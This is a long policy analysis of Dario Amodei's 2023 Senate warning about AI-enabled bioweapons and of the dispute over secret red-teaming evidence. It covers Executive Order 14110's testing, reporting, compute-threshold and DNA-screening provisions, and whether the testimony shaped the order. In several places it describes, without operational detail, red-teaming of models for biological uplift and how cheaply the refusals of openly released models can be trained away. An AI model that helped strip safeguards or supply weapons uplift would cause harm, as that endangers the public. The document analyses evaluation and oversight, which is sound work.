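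He also described a test directly relevant to Amodei's extrapolation. With developers' help, his team asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, using versions of the models that simulated their performance several months or a year earlier. The older versions were significantly less able to answer. This gave the public a comparison over time, which the testimony had lacked.

The comparison still had no numbers. With 10,000 attempts at each question, an improvement of two percentage points would be statistically significant, so "significantly" might describe a large change or a small one. Casagrande interpreted it as large. He wrote that his team would probably have judged the risk to be low a year earlier, and that models that could truly aid misuse might be available within a year. His estimate was shorter than Amodei's two to three years.

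The statement also includes an early result that supported the warning less. RAND and Gryphon had asked several teams with similar experience to plan an attack on paper, some with a leading language model and some with only the internet. The teams with the model did significantly better on operational planning, but there was no significant difference in the science. Casagrande suggested that current models might make too many errors to support a long scientific project, or that the researchers did not yet know how to use them well. He called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams, and said nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to show how much the models could help an attacker.

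Gryphon was working for AI developers, so Casagrande was not a disinterested outsider. But he volunteered the weak points in his evidence, and readers of his statement, unlike readers of Amodei's testimony, could tell which parts of the warning were based on tests and which on judgement.

### The case for withholding

The first argument for secrecy is that publishing the details would create an information hazard. An attacker could learn what to ask a model from an account of where it gives expert answers, and publication cannot be undone. Anthropic wrote that red teaming of this kind was likely to produce sensitive information and therefore required trusted partners and strong security. At the hearing, Bengio similarly argued that some research on defences against dangerous AI should be classified and shared only with trusted parties.

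Private briefings are supposed to make up for the loss of public scrutiny. Officials with security clearance can see the tasks and scores, call in their own scientists and decide whether the claim holds. This works only if the government has, and keeps, people who can judge the evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House had removed all the staff of its pandemic preparedness office, which it revived in the spring of 2026 during an Ebola outbreak, and had closed the National Security Council's health security unit. A company with alarming results in 2026 could still ask for a meeting, but it might have trouble finding officials qualified to assess them.

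Information hazards justify some of Anthropic's omissions much better than others.

| Missing detail | What outsiders could have done with it | Risk in publishing it | What became public later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Judge whether they matched real obstacles | High, since they show where a model helps | Casagrande described the questions in outline |
| Scores | Check the trend behind the forecast | Low if the tasks stay secret | Casagrande reported improvement but no figures |
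| Comparison group | Judge whether the model beat a search engine | Close to none | Casagrande reported the early RAND result |
| Experts' names | Weigh their experience and interests | Low for the public, though the experts might attract unwanted attention | Semafor named Gryphon |

Anthropic's later practice suggests that it could have said more in 2023. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk* described a small study of novices, disclosing that there was a comparison group, which way the result went and that expert testers had reached mixed conclusions. None of this would help someone carry out an attack. The passage still did not give the size of the effect.

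The wider industry was also still debating how much red teamers should disclose. According to Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024), more disclosure could improve understanding of models, but some feared it could also help adversaries.

### The critics and the replies they got

The most detailed criticism of the evidence came in autumn 2023 from the pseudonymous technology blogger 1a3orn. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn (2023) checked the sources on biological risk cited in a Centre for the Governance of AI policy paper, which argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn looked for evidence that a model would provide information people could not easily get elsewhere, and that the lack of this information was a real obstacle to making a weapon.

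None of the sources passed. 1a3orn thought Anthropic's statements were the best of them, and "more than zero evidence", but objected that they rested on data nobody outside the company could see. Readers couldn't tell whether the experts had also spent 150 hours trying to find the same material online, whether the model would still have helped someone who had textbooks and journal subscriptions, or how small the "small" effect was that Anthropic said already existed. Much of the remaining evidence relied on the MIT exercise, which 1a3orn criticised for having no control group.

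The essay also shows how a vague warning can become stronger as other people repeat it. The policy paper stated that red teaming of Claude 2 had "identified significant potential for biosecurity risk" and cited Anthropic's account, but in that account the company judged the present effects to be probably small. The same paper reported that judgement correctly elsewhere. An author with a score to cite would have had less room to describe one finding in two ways.

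1a3orn opposed bans on openly released models and in places went further than the evidence. The essay suggests that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded many of the organisations involved, might have got the research it wanted to support such bans. It also offers an innocent explanation, that policy papers overstated the results of honest but badly designed studies. The funding fits both explanations. 1a3orn believed that most of the alarming material from the MIT exercise was easy to find online, but based this on a handful of searches, which were no more a controlled experiment than the exercise was.

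Semafor soon reached a similar conclusion about the evidence, and quoted biosecurity specialists who thought that AI researchers underestimated the laboratory work. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States and the Soviet Union, stressed that working with fragile biological materials requires hands-on knowledge. Casagrande answered that the models were developing extremely fast and knew more science than he had expected. Anthropic declined to comment further on its findings. The specialists could therefore dispute whether the threat was plausible in general, but could not identify any flaws in the study itself.

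In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, several people replied to 1a3orn that the policy paper had not called for a ban on existing models and had said explicitly that it did not claim they were too risky. Its argument was about future models, so a lack of proof that current ones help an attacker does not refute it. A researcher who co-wrote a second study from SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where some of the MIT researchers also worked, accepted that some of the criticism of the study was justified.

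Another SecureBio employee defended the secrecy. The employee wrote that people who work on biological risk often base their views partly on evidence they think would be dangerous to share, so those views seem stranger than they are to outsiders who see only the published evidence. The employee also acknowledged that people can misread the secret evidence, and that secrecy makes such mistakes harder to catch.

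1a3orn agreed with most of that but concluded that an organisation that wants laws passed based on secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence and funding. It should explain what would prove it wrong, avoid overstating its conclusions, and pay trusted people who disagree with it to work on the problem together. An organisation can meet most of this demanding standard without revealing a dangerous detail. Amodei did badly at explaining what would prove him wrong but better at avoiding overstatement, at least in his written statement. He also wrote that it would be natural for outside groups and government to lead this kind of testing, which would have answered part of the complaint.

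The standard matters more when the warning comes from a company with a commercial interest in the rules it proposes. Scientists in many fields have financial interests too, but others can check their work by repeating it. In July 2023 nobody could repeat Anthropic's study, so senators had to rely on the company's good faith or on briefings the public could not see.

### Enough detail to believe it, enough detail to act

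A senator could reasonably believe in the threat without knowing any dangerous details, but would need a comparison between people with and without the model, results from models of different dates, and a competent person outside the company to vouch for both. All three could be public while the tasks stayed secret. Amodei provided none of them at the hearing, and Casagrande's statement provided a partial version of the first two.

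Choosing a remedy takes a different kind of detail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model makes ten more people capable of an attack. They might come from a group of 100,000 novices, each of whom has gone from no chance of becoming capable to 1 in 10,000. Or they might come from a group of 100 trained scientists whose chance has gone from 10 per cent to 20 per cent:

$$100{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 10 \qquad\qquad 100 \times (0.20 - 0.10) = 10$$

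The threat is the same size in both cases, but the best response differs. A DNA supplier that checks whether its customers work at real institutions would stop most of the novices but few of the scientists, who do work at such places. Security inside laboratories would do more to stop the scientists, with almost no effect on the novices. A legislator who knows only that the danger is real and growing cannot tell which of these measures to fund.

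Because Amodei's account did not settle such questions, it could support almost any policy. He used it to argue for controls on chips and for testing models before release. The Centre for the Governance of AI cited it to argue against openly releasing some future models. It could equally have supported DNA screening, which Soice and colleagues had recommended. All of these may be good ideas, but senators could not rank them based on the testimony.

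Detail about remedies can be harder to publish safely, because attackers can also use information about which stage of an attack a model helps with most. The detail does not have to be very precise, though. Casagrande expected larger experiments to show which kinds of information helped attackers most, and he thought the results could guide future controls. Even the small RAND comparison gave a specific result. The advantage those few teams showed was in operational planning, whereas Amodei had told senators about scarce scientific knowledge. If a bigger experiment had confirmed this, developers would have had a reason to extend their filters well beyond biology.

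## What did Executive Order 14110 require on biological risk, and what was carried out?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, 97 days after the hearing. The order covered subjects ranging from visas for AI researchers to labels for computer-generated images, but most of its provisions on biological weapons are in section 4, on safety and security. It required work on testing models, collecting reports from companies, reviewing scientific data and screening orders for synthetic DNA, all at the same time and without ranking these remedies.

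The full text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives each deadline as a number of days. Counted from the signing, they fall on these dates:

| Section | Task | Due | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a) | Guidelines for red teaming, and work on benchmarks | 26 July 2024 | Commerce Department, through NIST |
| 4.1(b) | Tools for evaluating models, including for biological threats | 26 July 2024 | Energy Department |
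| 4.2 | Reports on the most powerful models | 28 January 2024 | Commerce Department, and through it AI companies |
| 4.4(a)(i) | Assessment of AI and weapons of mass destruction | 27 April 2024 | Department of Homeland Security |
| 4.4(a)(ii) | Contract for a National Academies study | 27 February 2024 | Defense Department |
| 4.4(b) | Framework for gene synthesis screening | 27 April 2024, with funding rules 180 days after its release | OSTP and funding agencies, and through them grant recipients |
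| 4.7 | Guidelines for security reviews of federal data | 26 July 2024, with the reviews 180 days after the guidelines | Chief Data Officer Council, then all agencies |
| 4.8 | Draft of a national security memorandum on AI | 26 July 2024 | White House staff |

Nearly all of the order's requirements on biological risk were instructions to federal agencies. The only ones that applied to people outside government were the company reports, which were based on a statute, and the DNA screening rules, which were a condition of research funding.

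### Testing the models

NIST's guidelines were meant to help developers red-team their models, especially the most powerful ones. The agency also had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the two named examples. Section 4.1 did not require developers to follow any of this guidance before releasing a model.

In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST, published draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. It published a second draft in January 2025 but had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January.

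The Energy Department had to plan tools for evaluating whether a model's output could present a biological, chemical or nuclear threat, among other dangers, and to develop guardrails against those threats. The tools also had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities", the kind of extrapolation Amodei had based his forecast on. Because a president cannot appropriate money, the department had to carry out its plan only as far as its existing budget allowed.

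In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let the AI Safety Institute examine major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including their biological abilities. This was probably the closest the federal government came to the pre-release testing Amodei had wanted. But the agreements were voluntary and covered only two companies, and the institute could not have stopped either from releasing a model that did badly in the tests.

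Section 4.8 called for a memorandum on national security uses of AI and how adversaries might use it. Biden issued it in October 2024 as *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing by AI companies. Although Section 4.8 does not mention biology, the memorandum also gave agencies 210 days to draw up a roadmap for classified tests of whether advanced models could contribute to biological and chemical threats. Classified testing would let officials use realistic questions without publishing them, addressing the difficulty Anthropic had cited when it withheld its own tasks. The deadline was in May 2025, four months after Biden left office.

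### Which models counted

The order's reporting rules apply to a "dual-use foundation model". A model meets this definition if it has at least tens of billions of parameters, was trained on broad data, can be used in a wide range of settings, and performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of the order's examples of such a risk is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to biological and other weapons of mass destruction.

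That example concerns novices, so a model that greatly helped trained scientists but was useless to novices would not match it. Such a model could still have met the general definition, because the list of examples is open-ended.

The definition concerned what a model could do without its safeguards, as Anthropic's study had, so a company could not escape it by adding them. The reason was that users can often train away a model's refusals for a few hundred dollars, as Paul Scharre explained for CNAS (2023) three days after the signing. This approach suited models that anyone could download, but it was stricter on companies that kept their models on their own servers.

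Applying the definition directly would have meant establishing whether a model lowered the barrier for non-experts. In October 2023 there was no accepted test for that, so the order set interim compute thresholds to decide which companies had to report.

### What companies had to report

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Department had to require companies developing such models, or showing an intent to do so, to report to the government their training plans and how they protected the training from interference. The companies also had to report who held the model weights, how they guarded them, and the results of red teaming under NIST's guidance.

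Until that guidance existed, the order required companies to hand over the results of any red teaming they had done on four subjects. The first was whether a model lowered the barrier to "the development, acquisition, and use of biological weapons by non-state actors". The others were software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and models that might copy themselves. The four subjects did not include chemical or nuclear weapons, although the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model does.

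The reporting duty covered only tests a company had already conducted. A company that had never tested its model for biological risks had no results to report, and the order did not explicitly require it to run a test, pass one or delay a release. The order also set no qualifications for testers, so work by the graduate students Blumenthal had complained about would have satisfied the temporary rule, as would Anthropic's six months of work with biosecurity specialists.

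Even so, the order went further than the companies' July promises to share such information, because the government could now demand the results, although the public still would not see them. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun using the act to obtain reports from developers of the most powerful systems. That September Commerce proposed a regulation requiring regular reports, but it had not finalized the regulation when Trump revoked the order.

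### How the two thresholds worked

Biden told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the department defined them, companies had to report on any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. For a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was $10^{23}$, a thousand times lower.

A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computing, $C$, from the number of parameters, $N$, and the number of tokens in the training data, $D$:

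$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

A token is a small piece of data, such as part of a word or a short stretch of a protein sequence. The 6 is there because a model needs roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, and its developer needs about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. A biological model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training data would therefore need:

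$$6 \times 10^{10} \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 1.2 \times 10^{23}$$

This is just above the biological threshold and about 1/800 of the general one. A general model with 500 billion parameters would have to train on about 33 trillion tokens to reach the general threshold of $10^{26}$ operations.

The example also shows that two parts of the order fit together poorly. A dual-use foundation model had to be trained on broad data and have "at least tens of billions" of parameters. A model with 10 billion parameters is too small to qualify, and one trained almost entirely on protein sequences has hardly been trained on broad data. Yet the temporary rule covered "any model" above the threshold. The natural reading is that such a model still had to be reported, since otherwise the lower threshold would have had much less effect, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could have argued the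 opposite.

The order does not explain the lower figure. A likely reason is that biological design tools do a narrower job than chatbots and can be powerful with far less computing. The chatbots Amodei had warned about are trained mostly on ordinary text, so the general threshold of $10^{26}$ operations applied to them. Probably no model on the market in October 2023 had used that many, so the models that had worried Anthropic's experts would have been too small to trigger a report under the temporary rule. In practice, the rule applied to their successors.

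There was a separate rule for owners of large computing clusters, groups of connected machines in one data centre. They had to report a cluster with a theoretical maximum of $10^{20}$ operations per second for training AI. At that speed, a cluster would reach the two model thresholds in:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}} = 10^6 \text{ seconds} \approx 12 \text{ days} \qquad\qquad \frac{10^{23}}{10^{20}} = 1{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 17 \text{ minutes}$$

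Real training is slower because machines never run at their theoretical maximum for long. Even so, a developer could train a biological model past its reporting threshold on a cluster much smaller than the reportable size, while a large chatbot would need a cluster of about that size or much more time. The cluster rule was therefore less likely to catch biological models, and the government depended more on their developers to report them.

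A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. But it catches fewer capable models as algorithms improve, because developers can get the same ability from less computing. If algorithms become twice as efficient every year, as Amodei estimated, then after three years a developer can match a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations using an eighth of the computing, or $1.25 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The developer would not have to report the newer model unless Commerce had lowered the threshold.

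### What Homeland Security found

Section 4.4 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". It required the Department of Homeland Security to assess, within 180 days, how people might misuse AI to develop or produce such weapons and how AI might help to counter them. The department had to consult AI companies and outside evaluators, identify which types of model might pose a risk, and recommend ways to regulate or oversee those models.

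The Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office delivered the report to the White House in April 2024, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024). The 24-page document became public in June. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, dates the release to 21 June, while Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) dates it to Monday 24 June.

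The department thought that publicly available AI tools could make it easier to find information on making and delivering chemical and biological weapons. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reported that the department still considered access to a laboratory a hurdle, but worried that "cloud labs", automated laboratories that customers operate remotely, might reduce it. This went beyond Amodei's testimony, which had concentrated on scarce knowledge. Advice from a chatbot might be more useful to someone who can have an automated laboratory do some of the practical work.

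The department also warned that "known limitations" in American biological and chemical security rules could make dangerous research outcomes, including accidents, more likely as the use of AI increased. Fixing those limitations would mean changing the rules for laboratories and materials, whatever happened to the rules for AI.

Its recommendations covered a lot of ground. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* lists, among others:

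- criteria for protecting sensitive biological data, or keeping it out of public databases on which AI could train
- more careful practices for releasing source code and model weights
- a standard framework for outside testing before a model's release and for reporting hazards afterwards
- checks on the customers of high-risk tools and services
- training about weapons threats for people who evaluate models, provided they pass background checks or hold security clearances

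Homeland Security also wanted the government to write test questions for language models and set thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". Such a threshold would supply the pass mark missing from Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing. But the department only recommended developing one, and FedScoop found it unclear what this would involve.

Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office, told FedScoop that the leading AI companies had all made voluntary commitments and wanted to do a good job, but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job." The department found that companies took varied approaches and had inconsistent access to experts on chemical and biological threats. This finding supports Blumenthal's complaint that the quality of testing depended on the company doing it.

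Biden had asked for recommendations on regulation, including requirements for safety evaluations. Judging by press accounts, he mostly received proposals for guidance, shared standards and further cooperation. Nextgov noted that none of these were enforceable, so no company had to change its practices. A spokesperson said the office would look for ways to carry out the recommendations through existing federal groups and would include AI in its own threat assessments.

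### The National Academies study

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private institutions that advise the US government on science. Their study had to assess how AI could increase biological risks, including through models trained on biological data, and how it could reduce them. It also had to consider the possible consequences of using the government's own biological data to train AI.

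That last question matters because the government has so much of the data. It owns, helps to fund or otherwise supports many of the main biological databases, including some of the largest collections of DNA sequences and protein structures, according to *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Restricting such data might slow the development of dangerous tools, but medical researchers depend on it too.

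The order gave the Defense Department 120 days to sign a contract but set no deadline for finishing the work. The National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025, almost two months after Trump revoked the order that commissioned it. The committee concluded that existing AI tools could help to design relatively simple biological molecules, including toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch, and that nobody had the data to train a tool that could. It recommended that the government watch for new datasets that might change this. It also pointed out that a computer design is harmless until someone makes it, which still took laboratory skill and materials.

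These findings are more reassuring than Amodei's warning but do not contradict it. The committee dealt mainly with biological design tools, whereas Amodei warned that chatbots could teach people what specialists already know, a risk that does not depend on whether design tools can invent a virus.

### The review of federal data

Section 4.7 addressed the risk that government data that is harmless by itself could threaten security when someone combines it with other information. The Chief Data Officer Council, which brings together the officials in charge of agencies' data, had to write guidelines for identifying data that could help people develop biological and other weapons. Each agency then had to review everything in its data inventory and address the most serious risks, including the ways developers might use the data to train AI.

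Biden needed no new power over private companies for this, since he was telling agencies how to handle their own information. But a federal law already required agencies to make data public where they could, and they also had to respect that aim under the order. A review also could not recall files that people had already downloaded.

If the council took all of its 270 days, the agencies' reviews were due on 22 January 2025, two days after the order was revoked.

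### Who had to screen what

Section 4.4(b) addresses the risk that AI could substantially increase the misuse of synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA made to order). The Department of Health and Human Services had updated its voluntary advice to manufacturers on 13 October 2023, seventeen days before Biden signed the order. In its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Federal Register, 2023), the department argued that gene synthesis had greatly expanded the potential availability of dangerous agents because people no longer needed access to natural samples.

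OSTP released its framework on Monday 29 April 2024, two days after the deadline. OSTP's announcement, *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), recommended that manufacturers screen orders and said that federal agencies would require the researchers they fund to buy only from those that did. The framework applied to gene synthesis companies, cloud labs, contract research firms, and university facilities that make DNA for their own researchers. Makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA, had to check who was buying them.

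The screening rules came in two stages. *Providers* (2025), from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, describes them mostly in the framework's own words. Lengths are in nucleotides, the individual letters of a DNA or RNA sequence.

| | Before 13 October 2026 | From 13 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each stretch checked | 200 nucleotides | 50 nucleotides |
| What counts as a sequence of concern | A best match to an agent or toxin on federal control lists | Also other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity |
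| Orders from the same customer | No rule on combining them | Companies look for short pieces that could fit together |

The later rules would cover more sequences but be harder to follow. A company working from a list of regulated agents knows fairly clearly what to look for. Deciding whether some other sequence contributes to disease takes scientific judgement, and the evidence may be incomplete. A group of officials was supposed to review the definition before the second stage began.

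A company had to verify the identity of every customer. If an order contained a sequence of concern, the company also had to confirm that the customer belonged to a genuine institution and had a legitimate use for the material, and report suspicious orders to the authorities, including the FBI where appropriate. It had to keep its screening records for at least three years and protect its data from intruders. In September 2024 OSTP revised the framework to let companies skip the legitimacy check for certain sequences with no known risk.

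### How companies attested, and who checked

To show that it followed the framework, a company signed a statement. The CDC, the federal public health agency, drafted an optional form and estimated that it would take 20 minutes to complete. Someone authorized to speak for the company would declare that "to the best of my knowledge" it carried out the required checks. The company posted the statement on its website or gave it to customers and funding agencies. It had to update the statement by 1 January each year and give notice within 72 hours if it stopped complying.

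This procedure did not involve inspectors, but the order included two steps toward the "verifiable" screening Biden had asked for. Homeland Security had to develop a method for stress-testing companies' screening and report the results every year. NIST had to work with industry on technical standards and on ways to assess whether companies met them, though the order described these as for "possible use", so they were voluntary.

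NIST's partner was the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a non-profit group of researchers and companies. It published *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* in February 2025, after the order was revoked. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions*, OSTP also planned to explore independent audits. Until audits or something similar existed, buyers had to rely on the company's own assurances.

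### How the framework became a duty

Agencies that fund life sciences research had 180 days from the framework's release, until 26 October 2024, to make following it a condition of funding. The Energy Department did so on 22 November in a letter to grant officials, *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which turned a recommendation into an obligation.

The letter required officials to insert a standard term into relevant research awards within 30 days. The term required recipients to obtain synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, from companies that attested to following the framework. Recipients who passed some of the money on to other organisations had to include the same term in those agreements. A researcher whose supplier had attested falsely would probably still have met the condition.

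OSTP had given federally funded researchers and institutions a grace period until April 2025. When Biden left office in January, the Energy Department's term was already in force, but the general compliance date was three months away. The Biden administration said that funding agencies had met the order's requirement, and the Johns Hopkins centre found public documents from the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health that supported this. Those documents refer to the framework itself, which stayed on a government website after Trump revoked the order. In May 2025 he told agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR).

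The condition could also affect orders not paid for with federal money. A company attested to its practices as a whole, so one that wanted any federally funded customers had a reason to screen all its customers. The Johns Hopkins centre could not say whether a laboratory with both federal and private money could spend the private money at a company that had not attested, and advised such laboratories to buy only from companies that had.

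A company with no federally funded customers could decline to screen without violating the framework, and private buyers were free to order from it. An executive order could not easily close that gap, because the funding condition did not apply to people who took no federal funding. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation recommended that Congress write the funding condition into law and support screening beyond federally funded research. It also called for clearer legal authority to regulate gene synthesis, including benchtop machines.

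## Did the testimony shape the order?

Nobody who worked on Executive Order 14110 appears to have publicly credited Amodei's testimony with any part of it. The White House was already preparing the order when he spoke, and people with better access to its staff had been giving similar warnings for months. The testimony was probably not the reason the order included biological provisions, though it may have made them easier to defend.

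A claim that the testimony shaped the order should meet four tests. The testimony has to come before the decision. The order should contain something that appears in the testimony and is hard to find elsewhere. There should be some record that the testimony reached the people who drafted the order. Finally, the provision should be one that would probably have been missing or weaker without the hearing.

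### What was already under way

DNA screening had the longest history. The health department had asked manufacturers since 2010 to screen orders voluntarily. CSET recounts that by the time of the executive order, most commercial suppliers had committed to screening as members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, and biosecurity experts had been recommending stronger rules for nearly two decades. The department published a draft revision of its guidance in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, so worries about chatbots cannot have prompted it.

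Days before the hearing, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced one bill to require gene synthesis companies to do screening and another to have the government assess the biosecurity risks of AI.

The administration also had a wider programme on biological threats. *Remarks by Dr. Liz Sherwood-Randall, Assistant to the President for Homeland Security* (2024), a speech given six months after Biden signed the AI order, describes it. In September 2022 Biden issued an executive order to expand American biotechnology and manufacturing. A national security memorandum in October said that few other threats could cause catastrophic damage on the same scale and at the same speed as biological ones. The accompanying biodefence strategy aimed for new vaccines within 100 days of an outbreak. As Sherwood-Randall described them, these policies were more about manufacturing and pandemics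 than chatbots. But they meant that the White House already had people working on biological attacks, who knew the subject was important before the Senate hearing.

The closest forerunner of Amodei's warning came from Jason Matheny, who held senior technology posts in Biden's White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and then became head of RAND. On 8 March 2023 he told the Senate homeland security committee that AI posed grave security challenges for which the country was unprepared, including "the design of advanced biological weapons". Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, listed eight actions for the government. Several resemble parts of the later order:

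- working with NIST and others on international AI standards that give priority to privacy, security and safety
- considering a regulatory framework based on an evaluation of AI's risks and benefits
- considering requirements to track where the most powerful computing hardware goes and what people use it for
- spending more on biosecurity and biodefence

Matheny worried that AI could help design pathogens much more destructive than those in nature, whereas Amodei worried that it could help people without specialist knowledge carry out biological attacks. Matheny did not say when his scenario might become possible, and his eight recommended actions included neither gene synthesis screening nor biological red teaming.

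Matheny repeated the warning in April to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) quoted him on the "grave risks" of applying large models to biological weapons, cyber weapons and disinformation. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), RAND's short overview of the testimony, he said that such weapons kept him up at night because there were no reliable defences against them. He thought the models involved would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American technology, a concern Amodei also raised in July.

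In June Matheny appeared before the House science committee and submitted a statement, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023). That month he also gave an interview to the newsletter ChinaTalk, which published it in December as *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023). He suggested better red teaming and safety testing, stronger laboratory security and careful thought about releasing models openly, which he thought made sense even though nobody could forecast the risks precisely. The interview could not have influenced the order's drafters because it came out after Biden had signed the order. But it shows that the head of RAND favoured testing a month before the hearing, in much the same terms as Amodei.

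The only direct reference between the two men's Senate testimony runs from Amodei's written statement back to Matheny's March testimony.

### When work on the order began

When the White House announced the companies' voluntary commitments, four days before Amodei testified, it said that it was already developing an executive order.

An Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023) on the day of the signing described months of meetings before the drafting. Biden's science advisory council and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. He also questioned technology executives and civil society groups at several gatherings, including one in San Francisco in June. On 26 October he reviewed the final text with his aides in a meeting scheduled for 30 minutes that lasted 70.

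Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, later recalled in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he and others had worked out the case for restricting chip exports to China by 2020, but that it took them most of 2021 and 2022 to get the restrictions in place. If the AI order moved at anything like that speed, its main ideas must have been circulating long before the hearing. The comparison is loose, though, because Biden had told his staff that they could not move at "a normal government pace" on AI.

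The order's biological provisions alone assigned work to four departments and several other agencies. In the 97 days after the hearing, officials could still have added a clause or changed a number, but it seems much less likely that they devised the whole biological programme in August and had it ready by October.

The testimony came early enough to affect the order's final text but too late to explain why the White House was interested.

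### How much of the testimony is in the text

| Provision of the order | What Amodei told the senators | What others had proposed or promised before the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| NIST guidance on red teaming | Tests should be mandatory, and NIST could oversee them | Seven companies had promised to red-team for biological risks |
| Company reports to the government | Companies should report dangerous failures | The companies had promised to share information on risks; Matheny had suggested tracking powerful computers |
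| Lower compute threshold for biological models | Nothing | Altman had suggested a general compute threshold in May |
| Gene synthesis screening | Nothing | Federal guidance had existed since 2010; Soice and colleagues had recommended universal screening in June |

Amodei's testimony and the order are most alike on testing, where both singled out biology and gave NIST a central role. But NIST is the federal standards agency and had already published a general framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, so almost anyone who wanted federal AI standards would have thought of it.

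Wording is a better clue to the order's source than subject matter, because officials often reuse language that their colleagues have already approved. The order's phrase about lowering "the barrier of entry for non-experts" resembles the companies' promise of 21 July to look at how systems could "lower barriers to entry". Both texts also refer to the development, acquisition and use of weapons. Amodei's testimony instead referred to missing pieces and steps that a model could fill in. The order's phrasing therefore probably came from the commitments or from a source common to both texts.

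Anthropic may still have been an influence, since it was one of the seven companies. It may have suggested some of the language or accepted what the White House proposed. Either way, the exchange took place before the hearing.

The most distinctive part of Amodei's testimony was his forecast that the danger would arrive in two to three years, and the order contains no such forecast. Sherwood-Randall's speech didn't adopt his timeline either. She described general chatbots as a way for larger numbers of people with less scientific training to use new biotechnology, which is very close to Amodei's worry. But she said that the technologies might "eventually" lower the bar dramatically, and she invited her audience to imagine what a sophisticated group might be able to do in ten years. An official who accepted Amodei's forecast would probably not have said "eventually," though a speechwriter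 may simply have been cautious.

The only part of the order that might reflect Amodei's forecast is the requirement that the Energy Department's tools cover near-term extrapolations, but he was far from the only person making such extrapolations. Buchanan said he had been convinced since about 2020 that models would keep improving as developers used more computing power.

The order does not include Amodei's biggest request, which was for tests that models must pass before release. Biden probably could not have granted it without a new statute, so its absence is weak evidence about whether his staff found Amodei persuasive. It does mean there are fewer similarities between the testimony and the order to explain.

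### What officials gave as their reasons

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had taken notice of fake images of himself and his dog, and of software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. This led Biden to give priority to labelling AI-generated content. He had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which the villain is a rogue AI, and Reed said it gave him "plenty more to worry about". The published accounts contain stronger evidence that the film influenced Biden than that Amodei's testimony did.

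However, that story is weak evidence that the testimony had no influence. It does not mention the hearing, but it also omits biological weapons, and the order has a whole subsection on biological threats. The reporters may have left out the hearing because it did not matter, or because a short article could not cover every source of a very long order.

Sherwood-Randall's speech is more telling because it was about biological terrorism. She explained the administration's reasons at length but did not mention Amodei, Anthropic or the hearing. She argued for gene synthesis screening on the grounds that an attacker has to turn a computer-generated design into something physical, which often starts with ordering DNA. She described the AI order as one of four parts of a biosecurity effort, alongside work on laboratory research, terrorism and the protection of genetic data. A speech at a memorial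 event would not necessarily explain how an order was drafted, and officials rarely list the people who persuaded them, but she had an obvious opportunity to cite a widely reported warning.

In a later interview quoted by AlterNet, Buchanan also said that the Biden administration had been "very alert" to the use of AI in biology, and he pointed to the order's long section on it. He had become an adviser to Anthropic by then, so he had some reason to speak well of the company's warnings, but in the quoted passage he attributed the alertness to the administration.

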